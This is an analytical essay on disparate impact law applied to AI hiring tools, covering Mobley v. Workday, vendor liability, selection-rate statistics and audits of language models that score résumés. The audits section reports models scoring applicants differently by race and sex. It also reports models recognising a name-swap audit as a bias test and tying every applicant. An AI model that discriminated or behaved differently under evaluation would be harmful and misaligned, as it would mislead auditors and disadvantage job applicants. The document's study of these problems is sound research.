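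Consistency is less certain for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can get a different score on a second run. Kim and Eisler answer that such a model draws from a fixed distribution, and that rates across a large group stay stable even if individual results don't. They cite an experiment in which leading language models evaluated about 361,000 résumés and produced consistent disparities by race and gender. Their answer is reasonable because disparate impact concerns rates. But the distribution stays fixed only while the model, its settings and its instructions stay the same. If every employer writes its own instructions, a plaintiff may face hundreds of slightly different practices.

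Vendors also retrain and replace their models. A lawsuit can cover many years of decisions, and running today's version reveals little about how an older version treated someone who applied in 2021. Those older decisions can be reproduced only if someone kept the old version and its inputs.

Flatness seems to me the weakest of the three claims, because a model may be a single process but hiring seldom is.

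 One program may read the résumés, another may score them, and a recruiter often makes the final choice. With two stages, the share of a group that gets an interview is a product:

P(interview | group) = P(software advances | group) × P(interview | advanced, group)

Suppose 100 people under 40 and 100 over 40 apply for a job, and the employer interviews ten of the younger applicants and five of the older ones. If the software advanced 50 younger and 25 older applicants, and recruiters interviewed a fifth of each group, the software caused the gap. If the software advanced 50 from each group, the recruiters caused it. The final numbers are the same either way, so the plaintiff needs the counts for each stage. The statutory exception for inseparable processes may not help the plaintiff much, because software can usually record each stage separately. The exception is more likely to apply where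 recruiters and software influence each other, or where nobody kept the records.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of these ideas so far is *Mobley v. Workday*, a proposed class action that began in federal court in San Francisco in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) calls the case the first of its kind to broadly target the algorithms behind such software.

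Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and holds a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), he alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One was a job at Hewlett Packard whose qualifications mirrored those of his existing contract work there. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m.

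Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that it was only a software vendor, and that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because such agencies find candidates for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But Title VII and the age and disability statutes define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin ruled in July 2024 that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional functions to it, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to advance, whether a person or a program carries out that function.

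She also limited who counts as an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the hiring decision. The provider of the email service used to send the rejections is not an agent either.

Workday objected that Mobley had not named a specific practice, because its tools varied between employers. Lin found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory component, because so many employers in different industries had rejected Mobley. She found that the number and timing of the rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, were enough to suggest causation at this early stage. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because even if Workday knew about its tools' effects, that would not show it intended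 them.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which people aged 40 and over can choose to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes Workday's AI recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler quote this phrase to support their argument, but it is weak support so far because Lin was applying a lenient standard based mainly on the allegations. Her order only meant that potential members would receive notice of the case, and it left Workday free to show later that its system does not work in a unified way.

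Workday had warned that hundreds of millions of people might be eligible, because employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. Lin answered that the reach of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case. She also thought differences between employers did not matter at this point, because a single policy can have a net effect even if it has none in some places.

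By 2026 the case had four named plaintiffs, who had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarize Lin's June 22 ruling in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She held that California's employment law can apply to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also let one plaintiff argue that the software uses signs such as medical leave as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and struck out a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff, because the plaintiffs did not have permission to add either one.

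Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the age statute. Two federal appeals courts have sided with employers on this question.

The plaintiffs then asked to represent nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings with which Workday responded on November 10. In one it opposed the classes, and in the other it asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It made several arguments about practice and causation:

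- The case concerns three features, Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch, which two different companies built and trained on different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine Workday's role job by job.
- For most of the people who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that the AI features scored them at all.
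- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The first argument may only show that there are three practices instead of one, and the plaintiffs could try to prove a disparity for each. The comparison between employers does more to weaken the inference Lin drew in 2024 from Mobley's long run of rejections, since applicants also had long runs of rejections at employers that had the features turned off. The comparison includes no rates for older or younger people, so it does not show that the features treat the two groups alike. The lack of age data is probably the most serious problem for the plaintiffs.

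Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools have a disparate impact. The company denies that they do and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

### How responsibility divides between developer and deployer

The employer that deploys a tool remains responsible for its own hiring. In *Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court said that an employer cannot avoid responsibility by delegating a discriminatory program to someone else. Lin's rulings add the developer as a second defendant without relieving the employer of that responsibility.

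To explain why a second defendant might be necessary, Lin imagined a vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer conceded that the unaware employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination. This is a good argument for holding vendors liable for intentional discrimination, but it is weaker for disparate impact, because the employers would be liable for the tool's effects whether or not they knew. In disparate impact cases, the advantage of suing the vendor is mostly practical. Mobley would otherwise have needed to sue many employers separately over his more than 100 applications.

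Under this approach, a vendor's liability depends on what its tool does. A vendor whose program scores or rejects applicants by its own criteria can be liable along with the employer, but if the program only applies criteria that the employer chose, the employer alone is responsible. Developers that supply the vendor's underlying technology, such as a general-purpose language model, would probably fall outside the test because no employer has delegated hiring to them.

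The developer's liability may not depend on proving that a customer broke the law. Lin held in June 2026 that, under California law, an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity. That helps plaintiffs who cannot tell which employers relied on the software's scores. It also means that the employer and the developer may each blame the other with some reason, because the developer designed the model, while the employer wrote the job posting, turned the feature on and decided how much attention to give its results.

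An employer and its software vendor may also need each other's help to defend a hiring tool. The employer has to show that a practice is job-related "for the position in question", but it may be unable to explain how the model scored its applicants. Workday, a vendor, says that more than 11,500 organizations use its software, so it can hardly know what every position requires.

All this rests on one trial judge's rulings. Federal appeals courts elsewhere have held outside agents liable when employers delegated functions to them. In *Spirt*, the agent was a company that ran a retirement plan and calculated benefits from mortality tables that favored men. But the appeals court that covers California has decided only that individual supervisors are not liable as agents, and it could still reject Lin's view. The EEOC backed Mobley earlier in the case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday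 AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), but it has since stopped enforcing disparate impact law.

### What plaintiffs cannot see

Few lawsuits over algorithms have succeeded, even though disparate impact law seems well suited to them. Surveys suggest that more than 80% of U.S. employers use AI tools in hiring, Claims Journal reports, yet there has been little litigation. Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful lawsuits to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that an algorithm processed their application, let alone which one, and they see only their own result, not the selection rates for each group. Mobley had to rely partly on the hour at which rejection emails arrived to infer that software was rejecting him.

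Filing a lawsuit does not necessarily give a plaintiff access to the data from a company's bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes a ruling of May 29, 2026, in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over the data from its own tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected it. Workday had mentioned the tests in a public fact sheet, but Beeler did not think this waived the privilege.

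Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Workday hosts the data and its contracts let it disclose the data under a court order, but it has no right to obtain the data from customers on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own EEO-1 reports on its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire.

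The plaintiffs' lawyers were partly to blame for their lack of evidence. Lin noted in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that they had received a list of Workday's customers in October 2025 and had not subpoenaed any of them three months later.

Kim and Eisler argue that the obstacle is "informational, not legal" and treat matters such as trade secrets as secondary. Informational and legal obstacles seem harder to separate in *Mobley*, where the plaintiffs knew which company to sue and which tools to ask about, but legal rules on privilege and control of documents still kept important evidence from them. The privilege ruling also gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise. But a company would probably have to give up the privilege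 to use good test results in its defense.

Kim and Eisler propose three reforms, one of which is to let testers challenge algorithms. Civil rights groups have long sent testers to apply for homes they don't intend to rent, and the Supreme Court held in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982) that a tester who receives false information about available housing can sue. Testers could similarly submit invented applicants to a screening program, as computer scientists have already done on housing websites. But *Havens* relied on the Fair Housing Act's right to truthful information, and Title VII has no direct equivalent. Testing also misses some disparities, because sending identical résumés under different names shows whether the software reacts to names but hides any disparity that comes from real differences between groups, such as where people live or how long they have worked.

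Another proposal is to make employers, lenders and landlords report the outcomes of their algorithms by protected group. The model is the EEO-1, but that form counts only the people a company employs, so a useful version would also have to count rejected applicants.

On July 23, 2026, the EEOC formally proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report, five related reports, and the duty to keep the records needed to complete them. The agency argues that collecting racial data from every large employer, without any allegation of discrimination, may violate the Constitution and may encourage employers to discriminate to avoid enforcement. It would still request such data when investigating a particular charge, but that is little help with disparate impact charges, which it no longer pursues.

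Kim and Eisler would also give regulators a right to audit algorithms by demanding total results for each group, without demanding source code or other trade secrets. California already requires risk assessments for some automated systems, and the EU's AI Act requires some assessments of effects on fundamental rights, but neither makes companies regularly report outcomes by group. Because federal agencies are pulling back, state regulators would be the most likely to use an audit right in the United States. They would need access to both the developer and the deployer, because the developer knows how its software scored people and the deployer knows whom it hired.

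## Measuring the disparity

Title VII requires a plaintiff to prove that a practice "causes a disparate impact", but Congress never specified how large the difference between groups must be. Courts and agencies rely on two measures. A ratio compares the groups' selection rates, and a significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. The two can lead to opposite conclusions, and both depend heavily on whom the parties count.

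### The four-fifths rule and the z-test

Suppose a model screens applicants for a job. It selects 360 of 1,200 applicants in group A (30%) and 160 of 800 in group B (20%). If *p*₁ is group A's selection rate and *p*₂ is group B's, the selection-rate ratio is:

ratio = *p*₂ / *p*₁ = 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67

The EEOC (2024) sets out the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, which it now plans to withdraw. Under the rule, federal agencies divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, and generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of a disparate impact.

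The two-proportion z-test starts from the assumption that both groups have the same underlying chance of selection. The best estimate of that chance is the overall rate *p*, here 520 out of 2,000, or 26%. The test divides the observed gap by the standard error, which is the size of gap that luck would typically produce with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants:

z = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[ *p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂) ] = 0.10 / 0.020 ≈ 5.0

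By chance alone, z falls more than 2 from zero about one time in twenty, and more than 5 from zero less than once in a million times. The model selected 48 fewer applicants from group B than the 208 it would have selected at the overall rate of 26%.

Both measures point the same way here, but they come apart when the numbers of applicants change:

| Applicants in A and B | Selection rates | Ratio | z |
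|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 and 800 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 60 and 40 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.1 |
| 20,000 and 20,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 4.0 |

In the second row, the ratio is as low as in the first, but the model selected only eight people from group B, and three more would have raised the group's rate to 27.5%. In the third row, the gap is almost certainly real, and group B lost about 200 places because of it, yet the ratio is well above 0.80. A small employer will therefore often fail the four-fifths rule by chance, while for a vendor that processes millions of applications, nearly any difference will be statistically significant.

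Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. In that case, the agencies may look at results over a longer period, or at the same procedure's results elsewhere.

Courts have tended to give more weight to statistical significance. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about Mexican Americans on Texas grand juries, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a social scientist would doubt that a gap of more than "two or three standard deviations" was due to chance. Judges have since used that range in employment cases. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Watson* declined to set a number and called the four-fifths rule no more than a rule of thumb. According to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), statistical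 evidence will stay central to employment lawsuits even if the Guidelines disappear.

*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) shows why a court might ignore the ratio. Boston tested its police officers' hair for drugs. More than 99% of white officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed, a ratio of about 0.99. But Black officers failed several times as often as white officers, and those who failed could lose their jobs. A federal appeals court held that the statistically significant difference was enough for the first step of a claim. The difference didn't violate the four-fifths rule because the rule compares pass rates, and nearly everyone passed.

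Software developers have a further reason to be careful with these measures. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) notes that machine-learning research has put disproportionate emphasis on the four-fifths rule. *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) adds that courts use statistical tests to assess what a practice has already done, whereas developers use them in advance as targets for a model. If a developer tuned the model above to select 192 people from group B instead of 160, the ratio would reach 0.80, but the difference would still be statistically significant, with z at about 2.9.

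### The applicant pool

The parties will usually disagree about which applicants to count in the denominator of a selection rate. Suppose the job in the example requires a license, which everyone in group A has and 300 applicants in group B lack. If the model rejected all 300, it selected 160 of the 500 qualified applicants in group B, or 32%, and the disparity disappears. The plaintiff could reply that the license requirement itself has a disparate impact, and the employer would then have to justify it.

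In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the size of the disparity depended heavily on the choice of comparison pool. The case concerned intentional discrimination but relied on the same kind of statistics as disparate impact cases. A suburban district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Black teachers made up 5.7% of teachers in the county outside the city, which implies about 23 expected Black hires and a z of about 1.7. Including the city raised the share to 15.4%, the expected number to 62, and z to about 6.5. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which pool was right.

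Actual applicants can also be the wrong group to count, because a requirement may discourage people from applying. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted national figures showing that these limits would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The Guidelines also cover the opposite problem, in which special recruiting brings in applicants who are not typical of their group.

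Kim and Eisler argue that algorithms produce "the cleanest statistical evidence the law has ever seen", but someone has to choose which population to run them on. The same model and cutoff can produce a large disparity at one employer and none at another because different people apply.

### *Connecticut v. Teal* and the stage to measure

If hiring has several stages, a disparity at one stage can disappear by the end. The leading case is *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut required candidates for permanent promotion to welfare supervisor to pass a written test before it considered anything else about them. Of the 259 white candidates, 206 passed (80%), compared with 26 of the 48 Black candidates (54%). The ratio of the pass rates was 0.68, with a z of about 3.8. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees, who were already doing the job provisionally, failed and sued.

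The state then promoted 11 Black candidates (23% of those who had started) and 35 white candidates (13.5%). It argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defense, because Black candidates had done better overall.

The Supreme Court disagreed, five to four. Justice Brennan reasoned that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that promoting other Black candidates did nothing for the people the test had excluded. Justice Powell dissented, arguing that disparate impact is a theory about groups, so a plaintiff should not be able to prove a claim with group statistics and then dismiss the group's final result as irrelevant. Powell had a point about the logic, but his rule would have let an employer keep a useless test as long as it compensated for the results later.

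Under the Guidelines, agencies normally will not pursue one component of a process if the whole process shows no disparity. That policy only governs how agencies use their discretion. An applicant whom a screening program rejects can rely on *Teal*, even if recruiters later restore the balance among those who got through.

The cutoff matters as well as the stage. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only those who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have had higher selection rates than white applicants. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants would have had the highest rate, and with a cutoff of 3, the rates would have been nearly equal. The sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely,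 but an employer could change which group has a claim by moving its cutoff.

### Combined traits and missing data

Looking at one trait at a time can hide a disparity completely. For example, a model might select 40 of 100 white men, 20 of 100 white women, 20 of 100 Black men and 40 of 100 Black women. The selection rate is 30% for each race and each sex, but white women and Black men are selected at half the rate of the other two groups.

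American courts have disagreed about whether Black women can bring discrimination claims as a distinct group. A trial court rejected the idea in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), but a federal appeals court accepted it in *Jefferies* (1980). The Guidelines call for employers to keep records by sex and by race, but not by the two combined. New York City's bias audit rules do require impact ratios for combinations of sex and race.

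Finer categories make each group smaller, so real gaps are harder to detect, and they add comparisons, which produces more false alarms. Four racial groups and two sexes make eight subgroups, so there are seven comparisons against the group with the highest rate. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, the chance of at least one is about 30%. The defendant's expert will probably point this out if the plaintiff picks the worst of the seven results.

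Often the parties don't know who belongs to which group. The *Mobley* plaintiffs' data, for instance, does not include age. The EEOC (2026) notes that until 2005 it preferred employers to identify race by looking at their employees when completing its main workforce survey, and that it has never extended its reports to cover disability. Chien and colleagues, who studied 15 legal actions over algorithms, list missing group information among the five main gaps that researchers could help fill.

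Experts can estimate race from names and addresses, but mistakes tend to shrink the measured disparity. Suppose an expert guesses each applicant's group in the hiring example and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to selection. The apparent selection rates become 28.6% and 22.7%. The ratio rises from 0.67 to just under 0.80, and z falls from 5.0 to about 3.0, even though the model's decisions are unchanged.

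The Guidelines give employers some reason to keep data on their results, which they might otherwise be safer not collecting. If an employer has no such records and employs unusually few members of a group in the job, agencies may infer a disparate impact from the missing records.

### Audits of language models that score résumés

Researchers can work around missing data by inventing applicants. They give a model identical or randomly assembled résumés under names that suggest a race or sex, and compare the results. The method comes from field experiments in which economists sent fictitious résumés to real employers.

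Kim and Eisler cite the largest experiment of this kind as evidence of consistency. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) generated about 361,000 résumés for 20 entry-level jobs, with randomly drawn experience, education and skills, and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100. Women scored 0.45 points higher than men on average, while Black men scored 0.30 points lower than white men. Black candidates as a whole scored only 0.07 points lower than white candidates, so an audit of race alone would have missed most of the penalty for Black men.

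These small differences matter near a cutoff. If an employer advanced everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of candidates would qualify. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to qualify than similar white men, white women 1.4 points more likely and Black men 1.4 points less likely. The version published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 covered five models. *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that all five gave women higher scores and most gave Black men lower ones.

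If a group's selection rate falls 1.4 points from about 35%, the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.96, which passes the four-fifths rule. An employer would need roughly 9,000 applicants in each group for a gap of that size to produce a z of about 2. Few employers have that many applicants for one job, but a large vendor does.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave fourteen models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the applicant's name, and asked them to answer yes or no to offering each applicant a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers count toward the racial gap. With the 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo, only the applicant with the white name got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name did in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points. The thirteen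 newer models showed either no clear gap or a gap of up to 3.0 points in favor of Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo also favored men, while most of the newer models favored women.

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models, probably because developers changed how they train models to behave. But the older generation consists of one model, GPT-3.5, and three audits of it, including theirs, found three different patterns. An and colleagues found that it favored women and penalized Black men. Gaebler and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in their real teaching applications and found that it gave moderately higher ratings to women and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants. The audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different tasks, and a change of task may be enough to reverse the result.

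Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, made 22 models choose between two résumés, one with a male name and one with a female name, and then swapped the names. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, so men were selected at 0.76 times the rate of women, which fails the four-fifths rule. When the same models rated résumés one at a time, the difference was negligible. The paper's z of 34 is too high because the test treats choosing the woman and rejecting the man as independent events. A corrected z would be about 24, which doesn't change the conclusion. The models also chose whichever candidate came first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender.

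The wording of the job advertisement can matter too. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in a posting led models to favor non-white candidates, while coded language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) tested models that retrieve matching résumés instead of writing an assessment. They found a preference for white-associated names in 85.1% of their tests, though this figure doesn't measure the size of the preference.

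*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), the most careful of the 2026 audits, found almost no disparity between groups. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about jobs, loans and emergency patients to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, which was not significant after the correction. When the models ranked candidates, the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any measured effect of race or sex.

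The audits' results are therefore more consistent on the size of the disparity than on its direction. Most audits find a preference for women, but they disagree on race. The gaps are usually a few percentage points or less unless the model has to choose between two people. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result does not contradict Rozado's finding, because Rozado tested older models and did not allow ties.

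### What invented applicants can prove

This kind of audit is good evidence of causation. If two applications are identical except for the name and the model reliably scores one lower, the name caused the difference. But the result applies only to the model version, instructions and task tested. These researchers tested general-purpose models with their own prompts, not a vendor's product. A plaintiff could use such a study to make a claim plausible or to argue for access to the defendant's system, but would still have to show what that system did.

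A clean audit is weak evidence for a defendant, because a system like the one that sorted applicants by postcode would pass it perfectly. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from real applications, the selection-rate ratios changed little, and the models could still infer applicants' race and sex accurately from the remaining text.

Models may also recognize that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models a set of applications that were identical except for the names and asked what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They ranked all the applicants equally, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby. The ties therefore don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, but they make this version of the test uninformative. When the researchers mixed applicants of varying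 quality, the models volunteered that this was a test of fairness or bias only 2% of the time.

Even careful auditors can create a disparity by accident. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, rewording the instructions initially appeared to shift the models' results against Black applicants by 0.32 points. But the Black and white names had appeared on different applications, and once the researchers accounted for this, the effect shrank to 0.01. They also planted artificial disparities in the data to test whether their method could find them. It detected large disparities reliably but was unreliable for the smallest, which were about the size of the effects in dispute.

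The better evidence for a disparate impact claim is the deployed system's record with its real applicants, broken down by group and by stage. Swapping names in those applications can help explain a gap between groups, but the gap still needs a justification even if the swap changes nothing.

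## Judging the business-necessity defense

After a plaintiff proves a disparity, an employer can keep the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Congress defined neither term in the 1991 Act. *Griggs* does not settle their meaning, because the opinion used both a loose standard and a strict one. It required a "manifest relationship to the employment in question", which many employment tests have. It also called business necessity the touchstone, which suggests that an employer may keep only a practice it cannot manage without.

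### The failed study in *Albemarle*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) is the best guide to the evidence an employer needs, because the company had a validation study and still lost. Albemarle had reserved some of its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for skilled jobs had to score at least 100 on the Beta exam of nonverbal intelligence and 18 on the Wonderlic, a test that Duke Power had also used. Albemarle took the Wonderlic cutoff from national norms and didn't check it at its own mill, mainly because of the cost.

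Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. Supervisors ranked 105 employees, four of them Black, against their coworkers. The psychologist then correlated the rankings with test scores in ten groups of jobs. The trial court accepted the result, but the Supreme Court found four faults:

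- The results were patchy. The Beta exam had a significant correlation with the rankings in only three of eight lines of work. Among six woodyard workers, one version of the Wonderlic had a correlation of −0.25 and the other, supposedly interchangeable, had 1.00. Nobody had analyzed the skills each job required, so a good result for one job proved nothing about the next.
- The company had asked supervisors only who "did a better job", so no one could tell what they were judging.
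- Most of the jobs were near the top of their lines, while applicants started lower down. An employer may test for a higher job only if most new employees will probably reach it within a reasonable time.
- The employees were experienced and almost all white. The applicants were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

Hiring software can have all of these problems too. Hiring models often learn from data on a company's existing employees, who differ from its applicants, and some are trained to predict supervisors' ratings. A vendor that validates a model for one job and sells it for others also needs evidence that the jobs are similar.

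### From minimum qualifications to reasonable need

The Court's later cases set different standards. In *Dothard*, the case about prison guards, it said a discriminatory practice must be necessary to safe and efficient job performance. Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer* (1979), it accepted a rule against employing anyone who took methadone, although many of the people it excluded could have done some of the jobs safely. The Court required only that the rule significantly serve the authority's goals. *Wards Cove* adopted a similar test for all employers in 1989.

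Congress rejected *Wards Cove* in 1991 and sent courts back to the concepts in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other earlier decisions. But *Beazer* is one of those decisions, so employers can still cite it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes possible readings of "necessity" that range from allowing anything that raises profits, because it helps a firm avoid eventual bankruptcy, to making a firm give up any practice it could survive without.

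The strictest standard in the appeals courts comes from *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). SEPTA, the Philadelphia transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which about 60% of men and 12% of women managed. Judge Mansmann held that a cutoff with such an effect must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". SEPTA had argued that fitter officers are always better. FindLaw's *What Defines Business Necessity in the Discrimination Context* explains that an employer could use that argument to set a standard that excluded virtually all women.

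Judge Weis dissented in *Lanning* because SEPTA's officers patrol alone and on foot, and he thought employers should have a lighter burden when public safety is at stake. Another appeals court had taken that approach in *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), which upheld a college degree requirement for flight officers. The Department of Justice, which had also sued SEPTA, briefed the Supreme Court on whether the minimum-qualifications standard was right, but the Court declined to hear the case.

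When the dispute returned in 2002, the Third Circuit ruled for SEPTA in *United States of America v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority*. The judges kept the strict standard but found that SEPTA had met it. Its studies indicated that people who passed the run succeeded at typical police tasks at least 70% of the time, compared with at most 20% for people who failed.

SEPTA won again in 2007 against Douglas El, a driver who had lost his job with a SEPTA contractor because of a decades-old murder conviction. Judge Ambro had reservations about the policy, but El had offered nothing to rebut SEPTA's expert. According to testimony to the EEOC, the court required the policy to distinguish between applicants "accurately but not perfectly".

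*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) argues that the defense now covers almost anything that furthers a business's goals. That overstates the defense's breadth in the court that decided *Lanning*, but even there the employer won twice because it had better evidence. A good statistician may matter more to a plaintiff challenging a model than which version of the test the court adopts. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion would make the defense far easier to establish, and according to Mondaq it treats common selection procedures as presumptively lawful.

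### Weaker defenses for age and housing

In age cases, an employer has to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The laboratory in *Meacham* had to cut staff, so managers scored employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills and added points for years of service. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the employer but said that the business-necessity test doesn't apply in age cases. An employer whose model rejects older applicants therefore doesn't have to show that it needs the model.

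In an age discrimination case, the employer still has to show that relying on the model was reasonable. A 2012 EEOC rule lists relevant considerations, including whether the employer accurately defined the factor behind its decision and whether it assessed the harm to older workers. An employer that bought a scoring tool and never checked its results by age would do badly on both.

In housing cases, *Inclusive Communities* lets defendants keep a policy that is "necessary to achieve a valid interest". The Court compared this to business necessity but allowed for a wider range of interests, since Title VII's requirement that a policy be job-related doesn't fit a landlord or city. A zoning board, for example, may consider traffic or historic architecture. Courts have considerable freedom in applying this test, because they could read "necessary" strictly enough to match Title VII or "valid interest"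 broadly enough to make the defense much easier to establish.

A lenient business-necessity test would excuse nearly every predictive model. In 2019 HUD proposed letting a defendant justify a model by showing that its main inputs were not substitutes for a protected trait and that it predicted credit risk or something similar. Tenant-screening and credit models are built to predict such things. HUD dropped that wording from its 2020 rule.

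### Three kinds of validation

The Uniform Guidelines recognize three ways to validate a selection procedure. Each makes different demands on a machine-learning model.

Criterion validation, the kind Albemarle attempted, shows that scores correlate with a measure of job performance. The Guidelines generally require a correlation that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, but they set no minimum size. With 44 employees, a correlation has to be about 0.30 to pass, but with 10,000, a correlation of 0.02 is enough. An employer validating a model must test it on people who were not in the training data, because a model can memorize the cases it learned from. The employer also has no performance records for the applicants it rejected, so it can't easily show that they would have done worse.

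Content validation shows that the procedure is a representative sample of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. In *Ricci*, the consultants who wrote New Haven's promotion exams for fire officers had interviewed officers and ridden along with them, and the Supreme Court found the exams job-related. A model that grades a programmer's sample code might qualify if it grades the things that matter in the job. A model that scores résumés would not, because a résumé isn't a sample of the work.

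In construct validation, the employer must show that a trait, such as conscientiousness, matters in the job and that the procedure measures it. For software that is supposed to detect conscientiousness in video interviews, showing that it measures the trait is probably harder than showing that the trait matters.

Employers may never have to validate their hiring models. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) observes that vendors adjust their models to satisfy the four-fifths rule, so in practice their customers do not have to demonstrate business necessity.

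### Why a trained model passes so easily

Criterion validation was a real hurdle for Albemarle because it chose its tests first and looked for a correlation later. Training a model reverses the order, since the computer searches for whatever correlates with the target. If *f*(*x*) is the best prediction of an outcome *Y* from the information *x*, with squared error as the penalty, then:

Corr( *f*(*x*), *Y* ) = SD( *f*(*x*) ) / SD( *Y* )

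SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. The right-hand side is greater than zero unless the model predicts the same outcome for everyone. So if a model achieves its training objective and distinguishes between applicants at all, its predictions correlate positively with its target. Real models can still fail, for example because they memorized their training data or because the job has changed, but a competent developer will usually avoid the first problem and check for the second.

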